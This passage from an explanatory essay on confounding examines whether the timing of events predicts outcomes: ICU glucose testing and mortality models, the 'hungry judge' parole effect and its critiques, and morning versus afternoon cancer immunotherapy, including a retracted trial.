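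Vogelzang and colleagues replied in a letter the same year that the timing of the measurements might be responsible. Staff measure glucose more often in sicker patients, while a stable patient may have only the routine morning test. This can create a daily rhythm in the average reading even when each patient's glucose is constant. For example, suppose a stable patient is always at 6 mmol/L and has one test a day, at 6 am, while a sicker patient is always at 10 mmol/L and has a test every four hours, at 2 am, 6 am, 10 am and so on. The average reading is then 8 mmol/L at 6 am and 10 mmol/L at every other testing time.

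Weighting by time corrects this by counting each reading in proportion to the time it stands for:

time-weighted average = Σ (reading × hours until the next reading) / Σ (hours until the next reading).

The stable patient's single reading now counts for 24 hours, and each of the sicker patient's readings counts for four. Both patients contribute equally, so the overall average falls from about 9.4 to 8, and the average at every hour is also 8. Kervezee and colleagues report that time-weighted averages greatly reduced the daily variation in the real data.

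That result does not prove that the rhythm was an artefact, because weighting can also remove a real rhythm. If a patient's glucose rises and falls but staff measure it once a day, weighting treats that one reading as valid for 24 hours and flattens the rhythm.

Hiemstra, Stenvers and colleagues (2024), in *Daily variation in blood glucose levels during continuous enteral nutrition*, analysed 207,647 readings from 6,929 intensive care patients. They used only readings taken during tube feeding, so that mealtimes would not create a rhythm. Their regression gave each patient a separate baseline, so that frequent testing of patients with high glucose would not raise the average at particular hours. It also adjusted for carbohydrates, insulin and steroid drugs. Glucose still peaked at 9.6 mmol/L at 10 am and fell to 8.6 at 2 am, and the pattern was similar in patients tested frequently and infrequently.

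Hiemstra and colleagues also trained a boosted-tree model and computed SHAP values. Time of day ranked fifth of eight features, ahead of age and sex. Its importance may reflect a real biological effect. The uneven sampling that Vogelzang and colleagues described should lower average glucose at the hours when stable patients have their routine test, but the lowest point came at 2 am. Staff might still test a patient at 2 am because they fear that the glucose is too low, and separate baselines would not correct for that. Volunteers on continuous feeding in a laboratory also had a daily rhythm, but theirs ran several hours earlier. Measuring every patient automatically on the same schedule would show how much of the pattern comes from the decision to test.

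### When the routine changes

A predictor that depends on clinical routine can fail even if the patients do not change. Suppose the invented hospital starts testing everyone at 4 am so that results are ready for the morning round. The hour of the test no longer depends on anyone's judgement, so it no longer carries information about survival. A model trained on the old records will give every patient an 84 per cent chance of survival and predict 160 deaths among 1,000 patients, when 48 can be expected.

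Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how much predictive performance a model loses when it moves to other hospitals. The models used data from 7,762 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital and predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of records. Pike started with the latest measurements, then added their trends and variability, and finally their frequency and timing. The table gives the models' scores on the same scale.

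| Information in the model | Later patients at the same hospital | Patients at 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends and variability added | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Frequency and timing added | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The trends helped in both places, but the testing patterns helped only at the original hospital. When Pike gave each of the other hospitals equal weight, adding the testing patterns made the predictions slightly worse by another measure of error.

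Models trained on many hospitals did gain from testing patterns, both in hospitals left out of the training and when Pike applied the models to the Boston patients. Training on varied routines may teach a model the patterns that hold widely, but Pike could not isolate the cause because the two sets of records also differ in other ways.

Pike also simulated a change of routine by deleting three-quarters of the measurements at random. Models that used testing patterns had outperformed those that didn't, but they did worse than those models on the thinned records. Retraining on the thinned records restored their advantage, but the retrained models then did worse on complete records. A real hospital would not cut its tests at random, so these losses are only a rough guide to the effect of a real change.

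Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue against leaving timing out of the model, because the choice of tests also determines which results the model can learn from. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on patients admitted at weekends, when those who went on to do well had fewer tests. A neural network that learned to predict both the next test and the patient's survival was more robust to this change than models that ignored testing patterns. Switching from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is a milder test, though, than Pike's 204 other hospitals.

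*Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) isolated the contribution of testing more directly, starting with an early warning model that used only age and five vital signs. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without any of the results, raised the model's score from 0.831 to 0.849. Filling in missing results with normal values rather than averages also improved the full model, which makes sense if doctors tend not to order tests they expect to be normal.

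Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, addressed a different problem. A blood test shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that leads to it, so a model could seem to predict a complication that doctors already suspected. They therefore excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the tests and scored the model again. Its score for predicting death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, but its score for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Some of that fall may have come from losing patients with repeated infections.

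A simpler precaution is to test the model on data from later years, which exposes it to new routines. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) reviewed ten studies of children in intensive care and found that none had done this.

### Who orders a test, when and why

Hospital records show what happened and when, but usually not why. To interpret the hour of a test, an analyst has to ask the staff which blood draws follow a standing schedule, when rounds take place, who can order an extra test at night and what usually prompts one. The answers can differ between wards within a hospital, as the reversal in intensive care suggests.

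If the records distinguish scheduled draws from special requests, an analyst can use the scheduled ones as a negative control. When a fixed schedule sets the time for every patient on a ward, a doctor's worry doesn't affect it, so the hour should predict little about survival. If the hour still predicts survival, something other than a doctor's worry must explain it, such as different schedules for wards with sicker patients. A schedule change offers another check. If a ward moves its routine draw from 4 am to 6 am and survival stays the same, the remaining 4 am tests should be mostly special requests and predict death more strongly than before.

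Adjusting for severity is harder. Kervezee and colleagues point out that researchers must measure how ill patients are to compare equally ill ones, and the hour of a test sometimes indicates this better than the test result does. Studies of treatment timing have the same problem, because patients treated at unusual hours may differ from those treated at usual hours.

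## Parole hearings: meal breaks or the order of cases?

A case's place in a court's daily list can predict the ruling, just as the hour of a blood test can predict survival. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted easier conditions. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

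At the start of a session, the judges decided about 65 per cent of cases in the prisoner's favour. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The last few positions contain few cases, but even over the first 80 per cent of each session, the share fell by about 45 percentage points. That is a very large fall, given that judges have no legal reason to consider a case's position in the session.

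Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire of making decisions and then prefer the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. The finding became famous as the "hungry judge" effect. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how often writers cite it to argue that courts should have computer decision aids, because hunger doesn't affect machines.

### Why the order seemed arbitrary

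Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. They also gave each judge a separate baseline. In some versions they added the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges stopped granting requests once they had filled a quota, but judges who had granted more requests were more likely to grant the next one. A case's position in the session still predicted the ruling. In one version, the odds of success for the first case after lunch were about 18 times those for the fourth and later cases in that session, though the third case had no detectable advantage over those later cases.

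These adjustments cover only what the case files record, so the conclusion also depends on how the cases were ordered. According to Danziger and colleagues, the judge chose when to take a break but knew nothing about the next case, and cases were heard in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers couldn't follow the hearings from their waiting room and left through a different door, so they couldn't learn that it helped to come just after a break. None of 23 lawyers surveyed named case order as an influence on rulings, and 15 of 16 parole board members thought it made no difference.

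The files also showed little sign that the cases had been sorted. Prisoners in the first three cases of a session had 1.91 earlier imprisonments on average, and those in the last three had 1.95. Crimes were slightly more serious at the start of a session, which should have made early requests less likely to succeed.

This is decent evidence that nobody was deliberately exploiting the breaks, but the order of cases can be a confounder without anyone planning it. If a clerk puts certain prisoners last for convenience, and those prisoners have weaker cases, the success rate will fall during the session even if nobody involved knows about the pattern.

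### Prisoners without a lawyer

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard made this kind of objection in a short letter, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). After interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and collecting more data, they reported that the boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. These prisoners accounted for about a third of cases and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. Having a lawyer would then be a confounder (position ← lawyer → ruling).

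The objection also shows a gap in the original account. If the order of cases depends on when lawyers arrive, something else must determine when the board hears prisoners without lawyers.

How much of the fall could this explain? Suppose that every prisoner with a lawyer goes before every prisoner without one, and that position has no effect. The success rate would start at 35 per cent and end at 15 per cent, a fall of 20 points. With a less strict order the fall would be smaller. If 90 per cent of prisoners have a lawyer early in the session and 30 per cent do late in the session, the rate falls from 33 to 21 per cent. No mixture of the two groups can produce a rate of 65 per cent at one end or zero at the other. (The letter's figures imply an overall success rate of about 28 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the original data, so the comparison is rough.)

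Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients present their strongest cases first, which could push the early success rate above 35 per cent. But if several lawyers appear in one session, each with both strong and weak cases, the pattern should start again with each lawyer instead of running through the whole session.

The original researchers replied in the same journal. As Chatziathanasiou recounts, they denied that the prison of origin determined the order, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. They said too few lawyers had several clients for this to matter. When they added legal representation to their regressions, they found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings.

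The reply makes it unlikely that lawyers explain the whole pattern, which the arithmetic above already suggested. However, it does not report how much the adjustment shrank the effect. A fall of 60 points and a fall of 10 points could both remain "robust predictors", but would mean very different things for a prisoner. Adding one variable also cannot rule out others that the files omit, such as the quality of the lawyer.

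### A judge who never tires

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that the success rate can fall during a session even if cases come in random order and the judge never gets tired. In the original data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge avoids starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases of a session will tend to be short, and short cases are more often refusals.

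The simulation has four steps:

1. Create 10,000 cases in random order, 36 per cent of which deserve a favourable ruling.
2. Give each case a length that varies randomly around the average for its type.
3. Let the judge hear cases until the next one would take the session past 60 minutes.
4. Make that case the first one of the next session.

As a smaller example, suppose half of all requests deserve to succeed, favourable rulings always take seven minutes and unfavourable ones five, and a session lasts 12 minutes. The judge can tell how long the next case will take from the thickness of its file. The rulings in 12 typical sessions are as follows.

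| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case of the session | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Second case of the session | 2 | 6 | 25% |

After a favourable ruling, only five minutes remain before the break. In four of the eight sessions that start this way, the next request should be refused, and the judge has time to hear it. In the other four, the next request should be granted, but there isn't enough time for that, so the judge hears it after the break. After an unfavourable ruling, seven minutes remain, which is enough for either type of case. Four sessions start this way, and the second case is favourable in two of them and unfavourable in the other two.

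The four postponed cases then open four of the next 12 sessions. The other eight sessions open with a random case, which is favourable half of the time, so eight of the 12 openings are favourable, as in the table. The judge has decided every case correctly, granting ten of 20 requests, but the success rate still falls by 42 points within the session and recovers after the break.

A case's position predicts the ruling here because the merits of the case influence both the ruling and the length of the hearing, and the length influences the position. Position itself does not influence the ruling, so moving a prisoner to an earlier slot would not change it.

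Glöckner's simulation has longer sessions and more varied cases, so the effect builds up mainly towards the end of a session. With 15 minutes left, the judge can finish nearly every case. With five minutes left, the judge can finish only 12 per cent of favourable cases, compared with 46 per cent of unfavourable ones. Of 100 random cases, that leaves about four favourable and 29 unfavourable, so the success rate among cases the judge can still hear is about 13 per cent instead of 36. Because sessions differ in how many cases they contain, some judges run short of time as early as the sixth or seventh case, and the average success rate falls gradually.

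The simulated success rate starts at about 45 per cent and approaches zero at the highest positions. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of the observed fall, depending on how well judges can foresee the length of a case. Judges only need to know whether the next case looks long, not how they will rule on it. Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no details in advance, but a clerk's remark or the sight of a thick file might be enough to suggest a long case.

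The lower figure of 15 points comes from a simulated judge with no foresight, who stops once the time is up. The success rate stays flat until the analyst drops the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. The case that runs over the limit is more likely to be a long one, so dropping it removes more favourable than unfavourable rulings. Glöckner included this step because the original graph shows only 95 per cent of the cases in each session. But Danziger and colleagues explain that they cut the graph because few sessions reached the later positions. If they left out those positions for every session, the remaining positions have all their cases and the cut can't have created the fall, so the 15-point figure depends on an uncertain reading of one sentence about the cut.

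Time management also doesn't easily explain why judges granted about 65 per cent of the first requests in the morning, since a case that didn't fit at the end of one day would not usually come first the next day, before a different panel. Chatziathanasiou concludes from the various objections that there is no hungry judge effect. This seems too strong, because the objections establish only that rested judges could have produced much of the pattern. Glöckner is more careful and allows for an effect of fatigue, though probably a small one.

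The main reason to expect mental depletion to explain only a small part of the original effect is that the effect is so large. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent corresponds to almost two standard deviations, which the psychologist Daniel Lakens compares to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. A day on the bench is more tiring than a laboratory task, but probably not by enough to explain such a large difference.

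### New records from the same setting

The providers of the original records did not let the researchers share them, so outsiders could not test these explanations directly. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues collected new files from the same setting. Two of the four had also worked on the 2011 study. In 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, the approval rate fell from about 60 per cent early in a session to around 30 per cent late in it. After adjustment, each later place in the order lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases.

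Part of the difference from the 2011 results may come from how each study defined a refusal. Danziger and colleagues included postponed decisions, which made up almost half of their refusals. Meier and colleagues left postponements out of the main analysis, although these became more common later in the session. They report that counting postponements as refusals made little difference to their conclusions.

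In the new study, however, officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order at random, although late prison vans and traffic could change it. Eleven of the 12 characteristics that the researchers checked were unrelated to a case's position, but prisoners in the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those in later cases. A gap that large would be very unlikely in a random order, so Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that having a lawyer was related to the order.

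But the difference in legal representation explains little of the fall in the success rate. After adjustment, prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, so a 17-point difference in representation should change the success rate by only about 0.17 × 18 ≈ 3 points. Meier and colleagues also weighted the cases so that lawyers were about equally common early and late, and got similar results. This is a much better answer to the objection than the 2011 reply.

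Their tests of time management are less decisive. If judges postpone long cases until after the break, cases should get shorter during a session. Meier and colleagues found no such trend, but their 95 per cent interval includes decreases of up to 0.27 minutes per position, or 2.7 minutes over ten positions. Based on the average lengths in the original data, even going from granting every early request to refusing every late one would shorten the average case by only about two minutes, so this test could easily miss the effect.

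Leaving out the last five minutes of each session is more informative, because that is when Glöckner's judge is most selective. The estimated fall stayed about the same. It shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out either the first three or the last three cases of each session. Judges' time management probably doesn't explain all of this smaller fall.

Another result makes it harder to regard the order as random. Prisoners whose cases were heard later were more likely to return to prison, by 0.89 percentage points per position. Meier and colleagues attribute this to these prisoners' lower chance of parole and use position as an instrumental variable, like the phone's coin toss in the proposed Parkinson's experiment. Dividing the 0.89-point rise in returns by the 1.38-point fall in parole implies that parole lowers a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points.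 But only 42 per cent of the prisoners in the data returned, and the simple difference between those with and without parole was about 13 points.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 13 to 115 points. Meier and colleagues suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit unusually from early release. Alternatively, prisoners with worse prospects may have tended to come later. They would then get parole less often and return to prison more often, even if neither position nor parole had any effect. The recorded characteristics give little support to this, but the data don't include what people said at the hearings or the experts' opinions of the prisoners.

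### A court with fixed meal breaks

Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied a large American city court where judges have less influence over the timetable. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the next court date or to impose conditions, usually bail. The law requires this hearing within 24 hours, and the court roughly follows the order of arrest. Lunch runs from 1 pm to 2:15 pm and dinner from 9:15 pm to 10:15 pm, so a judge can't choose to break after a particular case.

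In 96,318 hearings before 41 judges, the release rate fell by almost 20 points between 9 and 11 am. But the mix of cases changed too, including the share with serious charges and the kind of lawyer. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these and many other characteristics, using a method that models both the time of the hearing and the judge's decision. The method gives the right answer if either model is correct, as long as the data include all the confounders.

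After adjustment, the release rate fell by about six points between 10 am and 1 pm, and by the same amount between 6 pm and 9:15 pm. It did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. Fatigue might explain the two falls, but it would be odd for judges to tire only before meals. An unrecorded difference between defendants could also cause a six-point change, or hide a real effect in the other sessions.

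Lunch provides a cleaner comparison because whether a defendant appears at 12:45 or 2:30 depends on such things as transport, paperwork and the length of earlier hearings. Defendants seen just before and just after the break also had similar recorded characteristics. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before it (95 per cent interval, −2 to +3 points). An effect like the one the parole graph suggests would have raised the rate by tens of points. The results for dinner were similar, although some judges seem to have worked through it.

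Bail hearings differ from parole hearings, and refusing release isn't always the easy option for the judge. So Shroff and Vamvourellis also checked how often judges agreed with the prosecutor's request, since agreeing might be easier for a tired judge. The rate of agreement did not change detectably during sessions or after lunch either.

Studies of other courts have found mixed results, so one can't assume a particular effect in a new court. Shroff and Vamvourellis mention a study of 284 bail cases in New Jersey that found some evidence of fatigue in the amount of bail, but none in how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation. Meier and colleagues mention asylum judges who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the opposite of the parole pattern.

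### What random scheduling would settle

A parole board could have a computer draw the order each morning from the full list of cases, including those of prisoners without a lawyer. A case's position would then not depend on whether the prisoner has a lawyer, which prison they are held in or how strong the case looks. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes a bank that already does something similar. An electronic system assigns loan applications, and the credit officers can't influence the sequence. The researchers also tested whether the time of the decision predicted repayment, because a difference could mean that riskier applications come up at certain hours.

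A random order would not be enough, however, because the cases in Glöckner's simulation already have one. The court would also have to decide in advance which case is the last before the break, and the judge would have to finish that case however long it took. In the 12-minute example, each session would then have exactly two cases, each with an expected success rate of 50 per cent. If a judge sometimes departed from the list, the analyst should compare cases by the positions the computer drew, since the judge's reasons for moving a case could bring the bias back.

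The court could also measure the effect of a break by randomising its timing, so that it comes after the sixth case on some days and after the tenth on others. Cases seven to ten would then come right after the break on some days and right before it on others, while their place in the day stayed the same. Some breaks could include food and others only rest. Danziger and colleagues could not separate the effects of food and rest because their judges always ate during breaks.

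If about 36 per cent of requests succeed overall, a study would need about 90 rulings from each kind of day, or 45 days of hearings, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual significance level. A six-point difference, like the ones in the American court, would require about 1,000 rulings from each kind of day, or 500 days. These estimates treat rulings on the same day as independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. A couple of months of random scheduling could therefore show whether anything like the famous fall is real, but detecting a small effect of fatigue would take several boards or several years. Even a clear effect would not show whether judges are too harsh before a break or too lenient after it.

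## Cancer immunotherapy: do morning infusions prolong survival?

Checkpoint inhibitors are antibodies that treat cancer by blocking molecules that restrain the immune system. Patients receive them by infusion every two to six weeks, usually at whatever hour suits the clinic. The hour still predicts survival, just as a prisoner's place on the parole board's list predicted the ruling. *Why does circadian timing of administration matter for immune checkpoint inhibitors' efficacy?* covers 18 retrospective studies, which look back at existing records. In 17 of them, patients treated earlier in the day did better.

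These studies usually report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in the other, among patients still alive at the same point. *Impact of time-of-day on immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy in cancer patients* (Bacalam, Puscariu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a study of 299 people with advanced melanoma, the hazard ratio was 2.04 for patients who had at least a fifth of their infusions after 4:30 pm. Among 713 lung cancer patients in France and China, it was about 2.1 for infusions after 11:30 am. A pooled analysis of 13 studies also found that patients treated late died at about twice the rate of the others.

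A survival benefit from morning infusions is biologically plausible. In mice, the number of tumour-killing immune cells entering a tumour rises and falls over the day, and checkpoint inhibitors work best around the time the animals wake up. Mice are nocturnal, so the human equivalent would be the morning. In people, some randomised trials have found weaker responses to vaccines given in the afternoon. Belančić, Golčić and colleagues point out in *Chronotherapy in Oncology* (2026) that clock time is only a rough guide to a person's internal rhythm. But if some patients' rhythms run late, that should make a real effect of infusion time harder to detect rather than create a false one.

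### Who gets the late appointments

The rival explanation is that sicker patients tend to come in the afternoon (infusion time ← illness → survival). Bosetti, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Overall survival according to timing of immune checkpoint inhibitors administration*, describe how this can happen at their hospital in Manchester. Patients with more symptoms or lower incomes more often depend on hospital transport, which makes an early appointment less likely. Frail patients may need to see a doctor before the infusion, which delays it. A patient's job and distance from the clinic can also affect both appointment time and survival.

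Soyfer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evidence for the impact of circadian clock*, studied 969 patients with many types of cancer at a Californian hospital. The cancer shrank, disappeared or stopped growing in 49 per cent of those treated before noon and 40 per cent of those treated later. But 65 per cent of the late group were first diagnosed at stage IV, when cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, compared with 56 per cent of the early group.

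This imbalance alone is too small to explain the result. Even if treatment controlled the disease 20 percentage points less often in stage IV patients, a nine-point difference in the share of such patients would account for only 0.09 × 20 ≈ 2 of the nine points by which disease control differed. Soyfer and colleagues adjusted for stage, age and ethnicity and obtained an odds ratio of 1.18 (95 per cent interval, 1.02 to 1.38) in favour of early infusion. They equate this with a difference of about nine points, but that is the difference before adjustment. An odds ratio of 1.18 would raise a control rate of 40 per cent to about 44 per cent. When they compared 236 early patients with 236 similar late ones, the difference was six points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

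Those adjustments also left out several differences between the groups. The early group included more patients on their first treatment (25 per cent against 19), and brain tumours were twice as common in the late group. A Chinese lung cancer study, *Impact of Blood Type and Administration Timing on Therapeutic Outcomes*, had a similar problem. Median survival was 34.3 months for patients treated before 1 pm and 22.0 months for those treated later, but the later group had more metastases and lower levels of PD-L1, a protein that helps predict whether these drugs will work.

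Suppose that frailty doubles the death rate, and that 40 per cent of afternoon patients are frail but only 30 per cent of morning patients. The afternoon death rate will then be 1.4 / 1.3 ≈ 1.08 times the morning rate, even if the hour of infusion has no effect. If 50 per cent of afternoon patients are frail, the ratio is 1.15. It reaches 2 only if every afternoon patient is frail and no morning patient is. Ordinary differences between patients can therefore explain a small hazard ratio much more easily than the doubling in the early studies, which probably has another cause.

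### Patients who live longer have more infusions

Many of these studies sorted patients by the timing of all their infusions, including those given months after treatment began. Suppose a hospital fits new patients in at short notice, so everyone has the first two infusions in the afternoon and all later ones in the morning. The analyst calls patients "late" if at least half of their infusions were in the afternoon. A patient who dies after three infusions then counts as late, while one who lives to have ten counts as early. The late group will consist entirely of people who had four infusions or fewer, and the time of day will appear to have shortened their lives.

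This is called immortal time bias, because patients can only join the early group by surviving long enough to have the morning infusions. A low threshold has a similar effect. Under the melanoma study's rule, a single infusion after 4:30 pm puts a patient in the late group if they had five infusions in total, but not if they had six.

Bosetti and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in records of 2,631 patients with various advanced cancers. Their early group received a median of eight infusions and their late group a median of five. They compared several ways of sorting the same patients.

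| How the researchers sorted patients | Hazard ratio, late against early |
|---|---|
| By all infusions | 1.48 (1.33 to 1.63) |
| By the infusions so far, updated each time | 1.30 (1.16 to 1.44) |
| By the infusions in the first three months | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.20) |

The second method doesn't use future information to sort patients, but some of the problem may remain. Patients whose cancer grows usually stop treatment and keep the label from their first few infusions, while those who do well continue and can still move into the early group. The third method limits this movement. When Bosetti and colleagues combined it with updating, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (1.02 to 1.26). They conclude that their study supports early infusion, but most of the original association disappears when only the first three months count.

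Bacalam and colleagues list other studies with the same pattern. Among 516 melanoma patients, late infusions predicted shorter survival when the researchers counted every dose, but not when they counted only the first four. In two lung cancer studies, the association disappeared after adjustment for the number of infusions. But that adjustment could hide a real benefit. If morning treatment works better, patients who get it live longer and have more infusions, so the number of infusions depends on the effect the researchers want to measure. Sorting patients by their first few infusions avoids this problem.

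Some researchers also chose the dividing hour by trying several and keeping the one that separated the survival curves best. *Circadian rhythms and lung cancer biology and immunotherapy* reports that the French and Chinese researchers chose 11:30 am this way. Even if the hour has no effect, one cut-off will separate the groups best by chance, and the reported effect will be too large. Small studies exaggerate the effect further, because chance differences are larger in them and striking results are more likely to attract attention. In *ChronoimmunoTOX*, with 41 melanoma patients, the hazard ratio was 0.25 in favour of the morning, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.80.

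The i-TIMES analysis drew on eight lung cancer trials that had recorded the hour of infusion without randomising it. It used a fixed cut-off of noon and only the first two infusions. HMP Global Learning Network's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Timing Does Not Impact Survival Outcomes* reports a median survival of 18.5 months in the early group and 15.7 in the late group among all 3,060 patients. When the researchers matched 775 late patients with 775 similar early ones, the medians were 17.3 months for the early group and 16.0 for the late group, so matching removed about half of the gap.

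ESMO Daily Reporter's *Meta-analysis shows non-inferiority of later versus earlier immunotherapy administration in lung cancer* (2026) gives a matched hazard ratio of 1.039 (0.925 to 1.168). The upper limit is below 1.18, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for calling late infusion "non-inferior". This makes a doubling of the death rate very implausible for lung cancer patients like these, but an increase of 10 or 15 per cent would still fit the data.

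### Imitating a trial with hospital records

Gonzalez, Datta and Rehmani looked for an effect of that size in *Morning versus afternoon administration of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (2026). They used records from 2010 to 2024 from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides medical care to US military veterans. Their approach, often called target trial emulation, is to describe the randomised trial one would like to run and then imitate it as closely as the records allow.

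In the imagined trial, patients with stage IV non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, are about to start a checkpoint inhibitor as their first or second treatment. They are randomly assigned to have their first three infusions either before noon or from noon onwards, and the outcome is how long they live. The records contained 4,688 eligible patients. Of these, 1,171 had their first three infusions in the morning and 794 had them in the afternoon. The other 2,723 had a mixture of times or fewer than three infusions.

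Comparing the 1,171 patients directly with the 794 would leave out everyone who died before the third infusion and ignore why some patients switched infusion times. Gonzalez and colleagues instead used inverse probability of censoring weights. The general idea is to follow patients while their infusions fit one of the two plans, stop counting them when they depart from it, and give more weight to similar patients who keep to it.

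Suppose 100 fit and 100 frail patients start with morning infusions. By the third infusion, 80 of the fit patients and 50 of the frail ones are still on the morning plan, because frail patients more often have to wait for a doctor. Each remaining fit patient counts as 100 / 80 = 1.25 people, and each remaining frail patient as 100 / 50 = 2. The weighted group then contains 100 fit and 100 frail people, like the original one.

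If the records don't show who is frail, all 130 remaining patients get the same weight, and the morning group looks healthier than it should. The method also has to adjust for differences between the morning and afternoon groups at the start, which random assignment would have balanced. This adjustment, too, can only use recorded characteristics.

After weighting, the hazard ratio for afternoon infusion was 1.15 (1.04 to 1.26). Median survival was 10.3 months in the morning group and 8.1 in the afternoon group. That gap is larger than one would expect from the hazard ratio. If death rates were constant, a ratio of 1.15 and an afternoon median of 8.1 months would give a morning median of only about 9.3. The hazard ratio lies inside the i-TIMES interval, so the two results are compatible, even though one group of researchers concluded that the hour matters and the other that it probably doesn't.

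### Chemotherapy as a negative control

Gonzalez and colleagues checked their result with a negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause should have no effect. They estimated the effect of infusion time in 7,951 veterans who had received chemotherapy. Chemotherapy kills cancer cells directly, so a daily rhythm in the immune system should matter much less. If frail patients or those who live far away tend to get afternoon appointments regardless of the drug, afternoon infusions should look harmful in this group too.

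The hazard ratio in the chemotherapy patients was 1.05 (0.98 to 1.12). Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that morning infusion has no benefit with chemotherapy and that this supports a causal effect with checkpoint inhibitors. But they show only that one estimate differs detectably from 1 and the other doesn't. To support their conclusion, the two estimates would have to differ detectably from each other.

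This is easy to check if the two groups of patients are independent. Hazard ratios are compared on a logarithmic scale, and the width of each interval gives its standard error (s), a measure of its uncertainty:

s for checkpoint inhibitors = (ln 1.26 − ln 1.04) / 3.92 ≈ 0.049

s for chemotherapy = (ln 1.12 − ln 0.98) / 3.92 ≈ 0.034

s for the difference = √(0.049² + 0.034²) ≈ 0.060.

The difference between the logarithms is ln 1.15 − ln 1.05 ≈ 0.091, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.10. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.060 gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.97 to 1.23. The data therefore do not clearly show that the hour matters more for checkpoint inhibitors than for chemotherapy. They don't show that it matters equally either. Reliably detecting a ratio of 1.10 would take roughly three times as much data in both groups. (Some veterans may have had chemotherapy first and a checkpoint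 inhibitor later, in which case the groups overlap and the interval would change somewhat.)

If confounding alone produced the 1.05, and the same confounding affects the checkpoint inhibitor patients, then 1.10 is also the best estimate of the real effect. Both conditions are open to doubt. The chemotherapy patients are a historical group, and clinics may have scheduled appointments differently when they were treated.

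The time of day may also change how well chemotherapy works. Kleeman, Riazat-Kesh and colleagues, in *Cancer Chemoimmunotherapy* (2026), note that the kidneys clear platinum drugs at different rates over the day, and that in one trial morning treatment with cisplatin caused many more cases of low white blood cell counts. Suppose afternoon chemotherapy lowers the death rate by 8 per cent, while confounding makes it appear 14 per cent higher. The two would nearly cancel out (0.92 × 1.14 ≈ 1.05), and the negative control would show little difference between morning and afternoon despite serious confounding. A drug whose effect is known not to depend on the time of day would make a better control, but one given by infusion in the same clinics may be hard to find.

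### The trial that seemed to settle the question

On 2 February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published what looked like the missing randomised trial, LungTIME-C01. Researchers at Hunan Cancer Hospital in China reported randomly assigning 210 patients with advanced lung cancer to receive their first four rounds of a checkpoint inhibitor and chemotherapy either before or after 3 pm. Median survival was 28.0 months in the early group and 16.8 months in the late group, with a hazard ratio of 0.42 in favour of early treatment. The median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 11.3 months in the early group and 5.7 months in the late group.

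Some experts accepted the result immediately. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Administering immunotherapy and chemotherapy in the morning could improve their effectiveness*, one cancer immunologist said that the study had established causality, and another said that morning infusions should become routine. The oncologist Ramón Salazar thought the effect was too large to be due to the time of day alone and asked for a replication. His caution seems right even apart from what happened later, because a randomised trial can go wrong for reasons other than confounding.

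On 19 February the journal's editors added a note about concerns with the article, and on 24 June, after a four-month investigation, they retracted it. Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study*, Applied Clinical Trials' *Nature Medicine Retracts Viral Lung Cancer Timing Study After Four-Month Investigation* (2026) and Kleeman and colleagues describe the problems, which include the following:

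- The researchers changed the main outcomes and most of the entry criteria after the trial had started. They also changed the hours they were comparing. The registration first listed 6 am and 6 pm, and the final cut-off of 3 pm dates from March 2024, about a year and a half into the trial.
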